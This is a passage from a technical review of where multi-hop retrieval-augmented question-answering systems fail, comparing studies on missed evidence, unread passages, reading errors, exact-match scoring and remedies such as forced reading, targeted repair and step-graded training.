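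In another test, Pothuru and colleagues changed a single fact in an otherwise relevant passage. For 51 failures caused at the second hop, the judge identified the faulty hop 49 percent of the time and the one-hop repair 59 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. A variant that repaired a hop and then let the agent redo all the later ones was right only 14 percent of the time. This variant tries the first hop first, and redoing the later hops probably replaces the damaged second search with a clean one, so the answer becomes correct and the variant wrongly picks the first hop. A rerun can therefore show that a repair works without showing which hop was at fault.

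### Could any query have found the passage?

A trace can show that a passage is missing, but not whether the search engine could have returned it. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* separates unreachable passages, which no query would have returned, from unasked ones, which the right query would have returned. This distinction determines whether to improve the search engine or the agent's queries.

One MuSiQue question asks who married the publisher of the abolitionist newspaper *The North Star*. The publisher was Frederick Douglass, and the expected answer is Helen Pitts Douglass. An agent using GPT-4o-mini came across William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper, and spent its remaining searches on Nell's marriage. The needed passage is missing from the trace, but the same search engine returned it when another version of the agent searched for Douglass's wife.

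A single successful query proves that a passage is reachable, but it is hard to prove that a passage is unreachable because nobody can try every possible query. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* therefore keeps the search engine, the documents and the model fixed, and changes only how the agent chooses its queries. The new agent keeps a checklist of open sub-questions, searches for one at a time, and answers when none is left or its search budget runs out. If it finds a passage that the original agent missed, the original agent could have found that passage with different queries.

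The table shows the wrong answers to 1,000 MuSiQue questions. The experiment used two embedding models, which turn text into numbers for the dense search.

| Label | MiniLM, original | MiniLM, checklist | Qwen3, original | Qwen3, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | 382 | 234 | 383 | 274 |
| Reasoning error | 52 | 138 | 45 | 121 |
| Gave up | 36 | 70 | 69 | 99 |
| Grading mismatch | 81 | 91 | 80 | 78 |
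| All wrong answers | 551 | 533 | 577 | 572 |

Wrong answers labelled as missing evidence fell by 148 with MiniLM and by 109 with Qwen3, but the total number of wrong answers fell by only 18 and 5. (The 533 may be too high, since the checklist agent's reported accuracy of 50.2 percent implies 498 wrong answers.)

The share of passages missed because the agent never issued a query that would find them can't be determined from these figures. Another query might still find a passage that the checklist agent also missed. The two agents also failed on different questions, so the drop of 148 is not the number of failures the checklist corrected. For this reason, *Beyond Retrieval Failure* does not treat the drop as even a lower limit on that share.

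Part of the drop may also come from how wrong answers are labeled. Each one gets the first label that fits, in this order: grading mismatch, gave up, reasoning error, missing evidence. If the checklist agent marks a sub-question as answered too early, the result counts as a reasoning error even when a passage is missing. The original agent has no checklist, so the same mistake usually counts as missing evidence. With Qwen3, reasoning errors and refusals together rose by 106, almost exactly as much as missing evidence fell. Some of those answers may still have lacked a passage.

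*π-CoT* gives a firmer lower limit because it tries different queries on the same questions. When the full question was the only query, a keyword search found no gold passage for 120 of 500 HotpotQA questions, 150 of 500 from 2WikiMultiHopQA and 279 of 500 from MuSiQue. Splitting each of these failed questions into several queries to the same search engine found at least one gold passage for 31, 23 and 32 percent of them, respectively. In at least that share of the apparent retrieval failures, the search engine could have found a gold passage with different queries. An agent that already searches several times would probably miss fewer such passages.

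In a routed pipeline, a passage may also be missing because of a misroute, which sending the same queries to every source would reveal.

### When the right passage lacks the fact

Even when a search finds the gold passage, the retrieved text may lack the needed fact. For example, a passage can name Trey Parker as a creator of *South Park* without saying where he was born. To find such cases, Mo and colleagues checked each hop in their MuSiQue runs for whether the search had found the gold passage and whether the retrieved text contained the needed fact. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the fact was present, without seeing the expected answer.

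Of 6,401 hops, 30.7 percent lacked the gold passage. In another 27.3 percent, the search found the passage but the judge did not find the fact. The remaining 42.0 percent had both the passage and the fact.

Mo and colleagues then tried two ways of searching again. Rewording the sub-question and adding three more passages raised accuracy by 8.6 points where the passage had been missing. Fetching 20 candidates and using a reranker to keep the best three raised accuracy by 25.3 points. Where the passage was already there but the fact was not, accuracy fell by 0.5 points.

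The large gain from fetching 20 candidates suggests that many missing passages had ranked just below the top three. The original query could reach them, but the agent never received them. Whether a passage is "unreachable" therefore depends partly on how many results the agent receives.

The 27.3 percent is probably too high. Mo and colleagues also report a stricter count of whether the search had found the passage needed at each hop, and by that count only 598 hops, about 9 percent, had the passage but not the fact. About 1,160 more hops count as having the passage under the looser count, but the number with both passage and fact rises by only 13. The judge read everything retrieved up to each hop, and it found the fact in 82 percent of the hops that had the passage under the strict count. It should have found the fact in far more of the added hops if the right passage had been there. The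 looser count may have included gold passages that belonged to other hops.

On the strict count, hops that had the passage but not the fact make up 18 percent of all hops where the fact was missing, compared with the paper's headline figure of 47 percent. However, if the change of −0.5 points covers all the hops in the looser count, most of those hops can't be ordinary missed passages, because searching again would have recovered some.

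The search engine doesn't seem to cause even the failures in the strict count. Dense search had 725 such hops and keyword search had 598. When both engines found the passage, 77 percent of the keyword search's failures also occurred with dense search. Some of the counted failures may be judging errors. People who checked 200 of the judge's decisions disagreed with 16, and in 12 of those the judge had missed a fact that they considered present.

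### Answers given without reading

An agent can also receive the right passage in its search results and never open it. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (Roh and Han, 2026) studied agents whose searches return up to five results with short excerpts. The agent has to open a passage to see it in full, and the instructions required it to open at least one before answering, unless an excerpt contained the exact answer.

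GPT-5-mini, on its minimal reasoning setting, answered 21.8 percent of HotpotQA questions, 26.4 percent of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 65.5 percent of MuSiQue questions without opening any documents.

Roh and Han assign each wrong answer to the first of four categories that fits:

1. **Too little reading.** The agent opened nothing, took its answer only from an excerpt, or opened passages that mention fewer than 80 percent of the names in the question.
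2. **Error after reading.** The agent opened at least one gold passage and still answered wrongly.
3. **Retrieval failure.** The search never returned any gold evidence.
4. **Unclear.** None of the above fits.

This order differs from the pipeline's, in which search comes before reading. If the search misses the gold evidence and the agent then answers without opening anything, Roh and Han's rule counts this as too little reading, while the rule in *FAIR-RAG* would count it as a retrieval failure. A low count of retrieval failures under Roh and Han's rule is therefore weak evidence that the search worked well.

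With GPT-5-mini on the minimal setting, 570 of the 658 wrong answers on MuSiQue fell into the first category, and in 515 of these the agent had opened nothing. But the lack of reading did not necessarily cause the error. Roh and Han reran 617 MuSiQue questions that the agent had answered without reading, this time with a rule that forced it to open a passage. Accuracy rose from 22.5 to 37.4 percent, a net gain of about 92 correct answers. Under tracing, all of the roughly 478 wrong answers in this group would have been attributed to the lack of reading, but forcing the agent to read corrected about one in five. On the other two datasets, it corrected about one in three.

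Many of the answers given without reading seem to have been guesses. Of the 980 that were wrong, 58.5 percent named something that did not appear in the first 300 characters of any result, and 23.7 percent named something that did. The split depends heavily on this cutoff. When the full passages are counted, the share naming something that appeared rises to 60.3 percent.

The rule that forced the agent to read also made errors after reading look more common. This label was added to 106 answers, all for questions where the agent had opened nothing without the rule, so the category grew because more answers could qualify for it. Roh and Han found that the rate of these errors did not change on questions where the agent had read something both with and without the rule.

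### How much does the order of the checks matter?

Roh and Han also counted the first two categories independently to see how often they overlap. Of the 3,807 wrong answers from all their runs, 46.5 percent fell only under too little reading, 21.4 percent only under an error after reading, 11.2 percent under both, and 20.9 percent under neither. They take the small overlap as evidence that the two problems are separate.

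However, their version of MuSiQue lacked the annotations that identify gold passages, so none of its answers could count as an error after reading. The published accuracies imply that 2,085 of the 3,807 wrong answers came from MuSiQue. Among the other 1,722, the overlap was about 25 percent. Errors after reading make up about 47 percent of these answers if the check for too little reading comes first, and about 72 percent if it comes second.

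The error counts in *π-CoT*, which uses Llama 3.3 70B to generate its logic programs, show an even larger effect. The system got 253 of 500 questions wrong on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The analysis checks each wrong answer for nine types of failure in a fixed order and assigns it to the first that applies. It assigned only one answer (0.4 percent) to the type in which the search found a gold passage but the model did not extract the required fact. When *π-CoT* counted each type independently, this failure occurred in about 92 of the wrong answers (36.4 percent).

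An earlier check in the analysis probably explains most of the gap. It looks for programs that could not finish because a fact was missing, and it accounted for 91 of the 253 wrong answers. A fact can be missing because the search did not find the passage or because the model did not extract the fact from it, but the analysis attributes the wrong answer to the missing fact before it checks for either cause. Only 23 answers had "no gold passage retrieved" as their first cause, so the share attributed to retrieval is probably too low.

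*π-CoT* scored answers by exact match, and about 17 percent of the 253 failures were correct answers in a different form, such as "Alachua County" where the reference was "Alachua". In *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, about 15 percent of the original agent's wrong answers with MiniLM were grading mismatches, in which the reply contained the reference answer but the judge marked it wrong. That analysis checks for mismatches first, so they don't inflate the other categories.

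On their own, the first-cause counts in *π-CoT* give no reason to improve fact extraction, but the independent counts suggest that it is one of the main problems. Better extraction might not correct all 92 answers, because some of them have other failures too. Recording every check that each answer failed would show which answers had only this problem. Rerunning those with the missing fact supplied would show how many become correct.

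## How often is the answer wrong although the evidence was found?

Some errors would remain even with perfect routing and search, because the reader can still answer wrongly with all the evidence in its prompt. In the simulated shop of Choi and colleagues, this happened for only 1 to 3 percent of questions. On the standard multi-hop benchmarks, the published figures imply rates between about 30 and 60 percent.

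### Reading errors in three systems

In *DetouR*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran four search agents on 1,500 questions each from 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA. An agent's searches return more passages than fit in the prompt, so a merging rule picks ten. One common rule favours passages that several searches returned. Because agents often repeat nearly the same query, this rule ranks passages they have already found higher and pushes out newly found pages. For one agent on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the share of prompts with every gold page peaked after two or three searches, then fell by 10.9 points as the agent kept searching.

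The replacement rule uses the links between pages. For example, one question asks where Nancy Lincoln's husband was buried. The page on her husband, Thomas Lincoln, has little in common with the question's wording, but the rule keeps it because Nancy Lincoln's page links to it. Under this rule, pages lost in selection caused fewer than 2 percent of the wrong answers. The searches had missed a gold page in another 44 percent of the wrong answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 41 percent on HotpotQA. The remaining 55 and 57 percent, respectively, were reading errors.

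The reader was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. When its ten passages included every gold page, it answered 43.8 percent of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 51.3 percent of the HotpotQA questions correctly. Chen and colleagues also tested it on all questions with only the gold pages, and it answered 48.8 and 57.3 percent correctly. The system itself scored 34.1 and 41.4 percent, so perfect retrieval would add about 15 points and still leave 51 and 43 percent of the answers wrong.

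A weak reader also makes better retrieval less valuable. The full system follows links both to select passages and to find missing pages. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it raised the share of prompts that contained every gold page from 59.3 to 70.4 percent, but accuracy rose only from 31.6 to 35.6 percent.

*PRISM* (Nahid and Rafiei, 2025) used GPT-4o both to select the evidence and to answer. Of the questions it answered wrongly, the system had found all the evidence for 37 percent on HotpotQA, 33 percent on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 54 percent on MuSiQue.

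In *STEM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) test a system that retrieves facts from Freebase, a large database of linked facts, instead of text passages. On WebQSP, a set of questions about those facts, retrieval was correct in 43 percent of the cases where the answer was wrong. This is well within the range of the other two studies, which also report shares of the wrong answers. The paper reports these cases as a share of all questions, which gives a much lower figure of 4.12 percent.

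| Study and benchmark | Reader | Reading errors among wrong answers | Reading errors among all questions | Accuracy with all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2WikiMultiHopQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 36% | 44% |
| Chen and colleagues, HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 33% | 51% |
| Nahid and Rafiei, 2WikiMultiHopQA | GPT-4o | 33% | 17% | 69% |
| Nahid and Rafiei, HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 37% | 17% | 66% |
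| Nahid and Rafiei, MuSiQue | GPT-4o | 54% | 37% | 41% |
| Yu and colleagues, WebQSP | GPT-4o | 43% | 4% | 95% |

(For *PRISM*, the last two columns follow from the published percentages, which fit 500 questions from each of the first two benchmarks and 263 from MuSiQue.)

The share of wrong answers that are reading errors is a poor measure of the reader, because it also depends on the search. If the search were perfect, even a good reader's errors would all be reading errors. The last column is a better guide, although the studies define "all the evidence" differently. Chen and colleagues count gold pages. Nahid and Rafiei seem to count supporting sentences on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, because they report more questions with missing evidence than missing gold pages could explain. Sentence counting is stricter, so it treats some errors as retrieval errors that page counting would treat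 as reading errors.

### How much is due to strict scoring?

Chen and colleagues scored answers by exact match, as did Nahid and Rafiei. Choi and colleagues used a language-model judge that agreed almost perfectly with people. Exact match must account for some of the difference in their results. Given only the gold evidence, GPT-4o scored 64.8 percent by exact match and 77.8 percent by F1 on HotpotQA, and 38.8 percent and 50.9 percent on MuSiQue.

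Comparison with an older result suggests that whether an answer matches the reference depends a good deal on its form. When GPT-4o received all ten candidate passages for each HotpotQA question, its answer matched the reference 44.2 percent of the time. The 2018 baseline of Yang and colleagues scored 45.5 percent in the same setting. GPT-4o is unlikely to be worse at finding answers in the passages, but the 2018 model had trained on HotpotQA's answers and could learn their usual form, whereas GPT-4o saw no examples.

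Still, strict scoring probably doesn't explain most of the reading errors. In *π-CoT*, about 17 percent of the failures on 2WikiMultiHopQA were correct answers in a different form. If the same share of the answers marked wrong in *DetouR* were correct, and all of those correct answers had been counted as reading errors, removing them would lower the share of reading errors from 55 to 46 percent. The true correction could be larger or smaller, because the two systems used different models.

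### Does a stronger reader make fewer errors?

Chen and colleagues also replaced the 7-billion-parameter reader with a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. With the same passages, accuracy rose from 31.6 to 46.5 percent on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 40.6 to 47.2 percent on HotpotQA. The gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA was about as large as the small reader would get from perfect retrieval. Some of it may come from better formatting, since larger models tend to follow instructions about answer format more closely.

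Small readers can be sensitive even to the order of the passages. In a test with a dense search, an early version of the link-based selection gave the reader more complete evidence on 2WikiMultiHopQA but lowered its accuracy by 1.5 points. Among the questions whose evidence was already complete, 71 answers became wrong and 56 became right. For 38 percent of the answers that became wrong, the reader had received the same ten passages in a different order. The new order put pages about similarly named people or things first, and the small model relied on them. Qwen2.5-72B showed no net loss.

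Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested even smaller models, from 360 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model first answered the questions without passages. Pandey then added a passage containing the reference answer and measured exact match separately for the questions the model had got right and wrong on its own.

| Model | Correct with the passage, after a wrong closed-book answer | Correct with the passage, after a right closed-book answer |
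|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 0% | 0% (11 questions) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.8% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.6% | 58.4% |

Allowing for differences in format would raise the 14.6 percent to about 21 percent. Pandey concludes that models of this size are limited more by how they use the evidence than by the search.

However, a passage can contain the answer without supporting it. One of the study's questions asks which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, and a passage could mention Denmark without mentioning Jutland. Pandey took the passages from a sample of about 2 percent of Wikipedia and acknowledges that some may mention the answer only incidentally. Half of the original questions came from HotpotQA, where a single passage often cannot supply both facts needed to answer a question.

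The results in *DetouR* suggest this problem is serious. With these passages, Qwen2.5-7B answered about 23 percent of all Pandey's questions correctly. With the real gold pages for HotpotQA, the same model reached 57.3 percent. Pandey ran a compressed version of the model and used different questions, but those differences seem unlikely to explain so large a gap. About a quarter of the 7B model's failures were refusals, and some of those may have been right, because the passage did not answer the question.

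### Is the evidence sufficient?

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to distinguish a reader's mistake from a gap in the evidence. A context, meaning the text supplied with a question, is *sufficient* if it supports a plausible and definite answer. For example, if the question asks what country Ali lives in, a text that says only that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient, because Paris could be in France or Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

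The test needs only the question and the text, so a system can apply it without knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels matched human labels on 93 percent of 115 examples. A check for whether the text contained the reference answer matched them on 81 percent, and 13 percent of the texts that passed this check were insufficient.

Evidence can pass a sufficiency check and still be incorrect or incomplete, so the check can fail to detect a missed document. In the headphones example, the order record and the general returns page could support the definite answer "30 days", so they might pass even though the clearance terms are missing.

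Conversely, the context can be insufficient even when the gold passages are present. Joren and colleagues applied their test to 500 MuSiQue questions, each with the 20 passages the benchmark supplies. The rater judged the context insufficient for 55.4 percent of the questions. This fits Mo and colleagues' finding that some gold passages seem to lack the needed fact. The rater's 93 percent accuracy was measured on other datasets, so it may be too strict about links between passages. But even if it is wrong fairly often, many of the apparent reading errors on MuSiQue may be flaws in the benchmark. GPT-4o's 38.8 percent with gold evidence is therefore probably a poor estimate of how well it reads.

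RetailBridge has much less of this problem because its annotators rejected questions with insufficient evidence. This selection raises the gold-evidence score, but the increase is justified because an answer that fails for lack of information is not a reader error.

Joren and colleagues found that the stronger models of 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5) usually answered correctly when the context was sufficient, while smaller models, such as Gemma 2, often answered wrongly or declined. When the context was insufficient, the leading models were still right in 35 to 62 percent of cases, but they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. An answer's correctness alone therefore doesn't show whether the evidence was sufficient or whether the reader model overlooked something.

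### Copying a fact or combining many

The amount of work left to the reader also varies. For the WebQSP question "what county is texarkana arkansas in", Yu and colleagues' system retrieved a fact linking Texarkana to Miller County, so the reader only had to recognise the right fact and copy the name. The scoring was also lenient when a question had several answers, because one correct answer was enough. The system scored 90.9 percent on this measure, but 76.2 percent on F1, which penalises missing and extra answers. Some of that difference comes from retrieval, because the system found less of the evidence for questions with many answers.

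Summaries require much more. *MSRS* (Phanse, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces two benchmarks in which models summarize material scattered over several documents. One uses chapters of science-fiction stories, and the other uses meeting transcripts. A language model scores each summary for relevance by comparing it with a reference summary, which was either written by people or merged from human-written summaries. The table shows scores out of 100 for models given exactly the gold documents.

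| Model | Stories | Meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.1 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4o | 68.2 | 53.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.9 | 53.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 70.7 | 58.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.7 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5 | 81.1 | 60.8 |

These scores are not percentages of correct answers, so GPT-5's 60.8 does not mean that 39 percent of its summaries were wrong. A human check gives a clearer idea of the errors. It found that DeepSeek-V3 left out several minor details in 40 percent of the story summaries. GPT-4o left out several minor details in 60 percent of the meeting summaries and several major ones in 35 percent.

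The results also depend on how answers are scored. ROUGE-2, which measures shared word pairs, ranks GPT-5 below Llama 2 7B on both benchmarks, probably because GPT-5 rephrases more. That ranking is implausible, but the model judge may also be biased.

The near-perfect scores in RetailBridge probably come from gpt-oss-120b. On the summaries, that model scored only 2.5 and 4.7 points above GPT-4o, which matched just 39 to 65 percent of the reference answers from gold evidence in *PRISM*. Such small gaps suggest that model strength explains only part of the difference between the RetailBridge and *PRISM* results.

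The readers in RetailBridge also received clean evidence, but other text in the prompt can cause errors even when nothing is missing. In *PRISM*, GPT-4o's exact match rose from 44.2 to 64.8 percent on HotpotQA and from 19.8 to 38.8 percent on MuSiQue when the prompt contained only the gold evidence instead of all the candidate passages, which included that evidence. Phanse and colleagues found a similar effect with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can read the whole story collection of about 960,000 tokens at once. It scored 61.3 with the entire collection, 70.6 with the results of a good search, and 76.7 with the gold documents alone.

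None of these studies varied the scoring, model, question quality and task type separately, so they can't show exactly how much each contributes. In *DetouR*, the small reader was clearly a major cause of wrong answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA, because a larger one did much better with the same passages. On MuSiQue, insufficient evidence and exact-match scoring probably matter more. RetailBridge was better placed on all four factors, with a judge that accepted different wording, a capable model, checked questions, and short answers drawn from clean text.

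### What is known about the newest models?

GPT-5 is the newest reader in these tests, and it is more than a year old. The gold-evidence scores for HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue come from Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o, which are older. The reading-error rates in *DetouR* and *PRISM* are therefore not reliable estimates for a current system.

Newer models probably make few mistakes when the evidence is short and clear. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, they made none on two-step questions with easily found evidence, but Anthropic's Fable still often failed on longer chains when the evidence was buried. The remaining reading errors may now occur mostly with long prompts and long chains.

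These results do not show how often a current model fails on HotpotQA or MuSiQue when the context is truly sufficient. To measure this, researchers could take the wrong answers where the search found all the gold evidence, regrade them with a reliable judge, and remove the questions whose evidence people consider insufficient. They could then give a current model the remaining questions twice, once with the retrieved passages and once with only the gold evidence. Questions it gets right only with the gold evidence would suggest that other text distracted it, while those it gets wrong both times would be the clearest reading errors.

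## What keeps an early error from reaching the answer?

A pipeline can limit the damage from an early mistake at three points: before it commits to a source, between steps, and just before it answers. Each remedy corrects only certain kinds of mistake, so whether it works is also evidence of where the original pipeline was going wrong.

### Searching every source before choosing

The most direct protection against a misroute is to search every source. The system in *RealRoute* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) splits a question into sub-questions and does this for each one. A router still names a preferred source, but its choice only affects how much of the prompt each source can fill. The system keeps more passages from the preferred source than from any other, ranks all the passages it kept together, and gives the best ones to the reader. If the reader reports that the evidence is insufficient,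 the system tries again and discourages the router from repeating its choice.

In the headphones example, the policy documents would be searched even if the router had left them out, but they would get a smaller quota. If the quota were two passages and the clearance page ranked third, the misroute would still lead to the wrong answer.

The table compares this system with a router that commits to one source per sub-question. The scores are exact match.

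| Sources | Reader | One source | All sources | Change in prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Wikipedia collections | GPT-4o | 49.3% | 53.7% | −31% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 46.1% | 48.0% | +25% |
| Wikipedia, science exams, biomedicine | GPT-4o | 52.3% | 53.0% | +36% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 46.0% | 45.7% | +37% |
| Two Wikipedia collections, science exams, biomedicine | GPT-4o | 56.7% | 56.7% | +37% |
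| | GPT-4o-mini | 48.7% | 49.0% | +40% |

Searching every source clearly helped only when the sources were two similar Wikipedia collections, where the question gives a router little basis for choosing between them. Even this gain is uncertain, because the GPT-4o baseline of 49.3 percent comes from the published results of an earlier system, DeepSieve. Every other score except the GPT-4o-mini baseline for the same two collections matches a whole number of correct answers out of 300, so both baselines probably come from a different set of questions.

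With three or four sources, the two methods never differed by more than two correct answers out of 300, although searching everything used over a third more tokens and more searches. Misroutes probably did little harm there, because the sources were easier to tell apart. But Liu and colleagues did not run a gold-source oracle, so they could not rule out that the wider search corrected some misroutes and lost as many answers to distractors.

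### Repairing only the step that failed

RetailRAG, which Choi and colleagues tested in their simulated shop, can correct a plan while carrying it out. A language model checks for signs of failure, such as an empty result or a total of zero, and identifies a likely cause, such as a wrong column name or an overly strict filter. It then rewrites only the failed step and keeps the earlier results. The Danish encyclopedia's cascade also used empty results as the signal to search again.

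Choi and colleagues removed the database summary, the routed planning and the repairs one at a time to measure how much each contributed. Accuracy fell most without the summary or the repairs, especially on two-step questions. The full system scored 42.9 percent, and every reduced version scored above the best rival system's 29.3 percent, so removing the repairs lowered accuracy by less than 13.6 points.

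Choi and colleagues measured the effect of retrying more precisely by giving four of the rival systems RetailRAG's database summary, first alone and then with RetailRAG's retry policy.

| System | Accuracy with summary | With summary and retries | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 10.2% | 16.5% | 4.3 → 6.2 |
| MAC-SQL | 20.5% | 27.0% | 3.1 → 5.0 |
| TableRAG | 22.9% | 23.0% | 6.2 → 6.8 |
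| HetaRAG | 33.6% | 36.8% | 23.4 → 27.6 |

Retries added more than six points to two of the systems, using about two extra calls per question. They added almost nothing to TableRAG, which made few extra calls.

These gains suggest that some of the loss came from queries that failed visibly. Most wrong answers remained, probably because a wrong result often looks normal. A text search, for example, usually returns something, so no empty result triggers a repair.

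Incomplete database results can also look normal. When Choi and colleagues added misspellings, mixed date formats and other noise to the shop's records, accuracy on 200 questions fell from 41 to 23 percent, mainly because the agent treated corrupted names and categories as exact and missed matching records. A query for a seller's revenue could then return a total that was too low but not zero, and nothing would trigger a repair.

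### Grading each step during training

Developers can also train a model to make fewer bad steps in the first place. Training that rewards only the final answer also rewards runs that reach it by luck. *PRO-Step* (September 2026) adds a grade for each step:

1. A language model, QwQ-32B, labels 109,664 steps from sample runs as good or bad and explains each label.
2. A smaller model learns to grade steps from these labels.
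3. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, tries several possible next steps at each point of a training question. The system pairs a better step with a worse one, based on the grades and on the answers the steps led to.
4. The agent learns to prefer the better step in each of 15,877 pairs.

The grader is needed only for training, so it adds no computation when the agent answers questions. Across five question sets, average exact match was 34.5 percent with the grades and 32.7 percent with pairs chosen only by the final answer.

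The grades changed how the agent reached its answers more than how many it got right. On 1,500 questions, they raised the number of correct answers from 447 to 474 and lowered the share of correct answers with a flawed earlier step from 40.3 to 26.8 percent. Correct answers without a flawed step therefore rose by about 80, while the total rose by 27. QwQ-32B judged these steps by the same rules it had used for the training labels, so it may have favoured the kind of step the agent had learned to produce.

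*PRO-Step* also examines questions for which the first search missed the gold passage but a later one found it. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, its agent answered 52.8 percent of these correctly, compared with 47.4 percent for Search-R1, an agent trained on final answers. The paper presents this as better recovery from early errors, but the lead was larger, 54.6 to 42.5 percent, when the first search had found the passage and there was no miss to recover from. On HotpotQA, the lead was slightly larger when only a later search found the passage.

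The agent's two scores on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 52.8 and 54.6 percent, are close, so finding the passage late did little harm. Never finding it did more harm. The published counts imply that this happened for about 40 percent of the questions, and that the agent answered only about 30 percent of those correctly.

An attempt to extend the training failed. For 1,456 questions that the agent had not answered correctly, *PRO-Step* put the grader's criticism into the prompt and had the untrained model continue from the last sound step. The training data then included 20,567 pairs of preferred and rejected steps. During training, the agent's accuracy at telling the two apart rose from 81 to 91 percent, but its average exact match fell from 34.5 to 23.8 percent.

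*PRO-Step* attributes the drop to a mismatch between training and use. The new examples contained long comments on the criticism, and the agent learned to write in that style even though it receives no criticism when it answers real questions. This is plausible, but the paper did not test it by removing the comments. The result covers only criticism used to create training examples, so criticism during a live run might still help.

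### Making the agent read before it answers

The software around Roh and Han's agent enforces their rule against answering without reading. It rejects any answer the agent gives before reading anything, and prompts the agent to open a promising passage.

The table shows the effect on GPT-5-mini at its minimal reasoning setting, with 1,000 questions per dataset. In the last column, the software added the text of the top search result to the conversation without making the agent open it.

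| Dataset | No rule | Reading required | Text added automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 79.6% | 82.8% | 79.5% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 64.4% | 69.7% | 57.0% |
| MuSiQue | 34.2% | 43.6% | 38.1% |

On the two datasets with annotated passages, 94 percent of the forced reads opened a gold passage. In these cases, the search had already found useful evidence, and the loss occurred because the agent didn't read it. The rule would help much less if the search returned only irrelevant passages.

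The reason adding the text automatically worked so much worse is less clear. In a further test on 500 MuSiQue questions, the reading rule added 8.2 points. Presenting the text as the result of a read that the agent had not requested added 5.2, and presenting it as a user's message added 4.4. Roh and Han suggest that an agent makes better use of a passage it has chosen to open, but they do not regard this as proven. A written instruction to read first also reduced the number of unread answers but did not produce the same gain in accuracy.

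The rule can lower accuracy when an agent already reads reliably. At medium reasoning effort, on 100 questions per dataset, accuracy fell from 90 to 83 percent on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 74 to 70 percent on MuSiQue, and did not change on HotpotQA. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the share of runs that reached the step limit rose from 15 to 35 percent. All eight answers that the rule changed from right to wrong came from runs that hit this limit.

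However, more reasoning can lead a model to read less often. When Roh and Han gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 1,024 thinking tokens, the share of questions it answered without reading rose by 6 to 43 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The model also gave 44 to 73 fewer correct answers per 1,000 questions. A developer can check whether an agent needs the rule by counting the answers in its logs that it gave without reading, which requires no annotated evidence.

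### Repairing a run after a wrong answer

Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor-RAG*, repair an agent's run after it has ended in a wrong answer. A small model trained for diagnosis identifies the earliest mistake and its type. The system keeps everything before that point and chooses a repair to match:

- If the answer is right but in the wrong form, it rewrites the answer.
- If the evidence is sufficient but the reasoning is wrong, it reasons again from the same documents.
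- If a sensible query missed the evidence, it rewords the query and fetches more results.
- If the query itself was misguided, it makes a new plan from that point.

The table shows the share of wrong answers that became exact matches, averaged over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. The model was Qwen3-8B, and each row is a different search agent.

| Agent | Complete rerun | Targeted repair |
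|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 12.2% | 21.8% |
| Search-o1 | 9.8% | 22.5% |
| Search-R1 | 16.6% | 19.8% |

Targeted repair, including diagnosis, was also 1.7 to 4 times as fast as a complete rerun. Information about the type of error helped more than information about its location. On MuSiQue, the average gain in exact match fell from 11.4 to 6.3 points without the type and to 8.6 without the location.

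The repairs worked least well on errors that began with missing evidence. They corrected only 17.1 percent of failed searches and 13.1 percent of misguided ones, compared with 39.5 percent of format errors and 24.1 percent of reasoning errors. Correcting a format error raises exact match but helps the user little, since the answer was already right. Mo and colleagues found that fetching more candidates can recover some missing passages.

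In all these tests, Jiao and colleagues used only answers they knew were wrong from the reference answers. A deployed system doesn't have that information, and it may damage correct answers if it tries to repair everything. The invented shop assistant gave 901 wrong and 1,099 correct answers. Repairing 20 percent of the wrong ones would add about 180 correct answers. If the same process spoiled 10 percent of the correct ones, it would lose about 110, for a net gain of about 70. If it spoiled about 16 percent, there would be no net gain. The value of the repair therefore depends on a checker that can identify the wrong answers.

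### When the checker is fooled by the same passages

A checker is most useful when it catches mistakes that earlier steps miss. Suppose a system's first check lets through 100 questions with incomplete evidence. A second check that catches 70 percent of such cases, independently of the first, would leave 30. But if the passages that misled the first check also mislead the second, nearly all 100 could remain.

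Roh and Han (2026), in *CoVeR*, studied this problem in an agent that decides after each search whether it has enough evidence to stop. A language model, the verifier, reads everything found so far and judges whether it supports each claim needed for the answer. This is reliable but expensive, so they tested a cheaper signal based on similarity. The system compares each needed claim c with each retrieved sentence s, as a dense search would, and measures how far the least-covered claim is from its closest sentence:

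gap = the largest value, over all claims c, of (1 − the highest similarity between c and any sentence s)

If the gap is above 0.16, the system skips the verifier and continues searching. Otherwise, the verifier decides whether to continue. One question asks which of two films, *Remember the Day* or *Cast Up by the Sea*, had the director who died earlier. After two searches, the system had not identified the second film's director and the gap was 0.18, so the system searched again. The third search found the director's name, the gap fell to 0.13, and the verifier approved the evidence.

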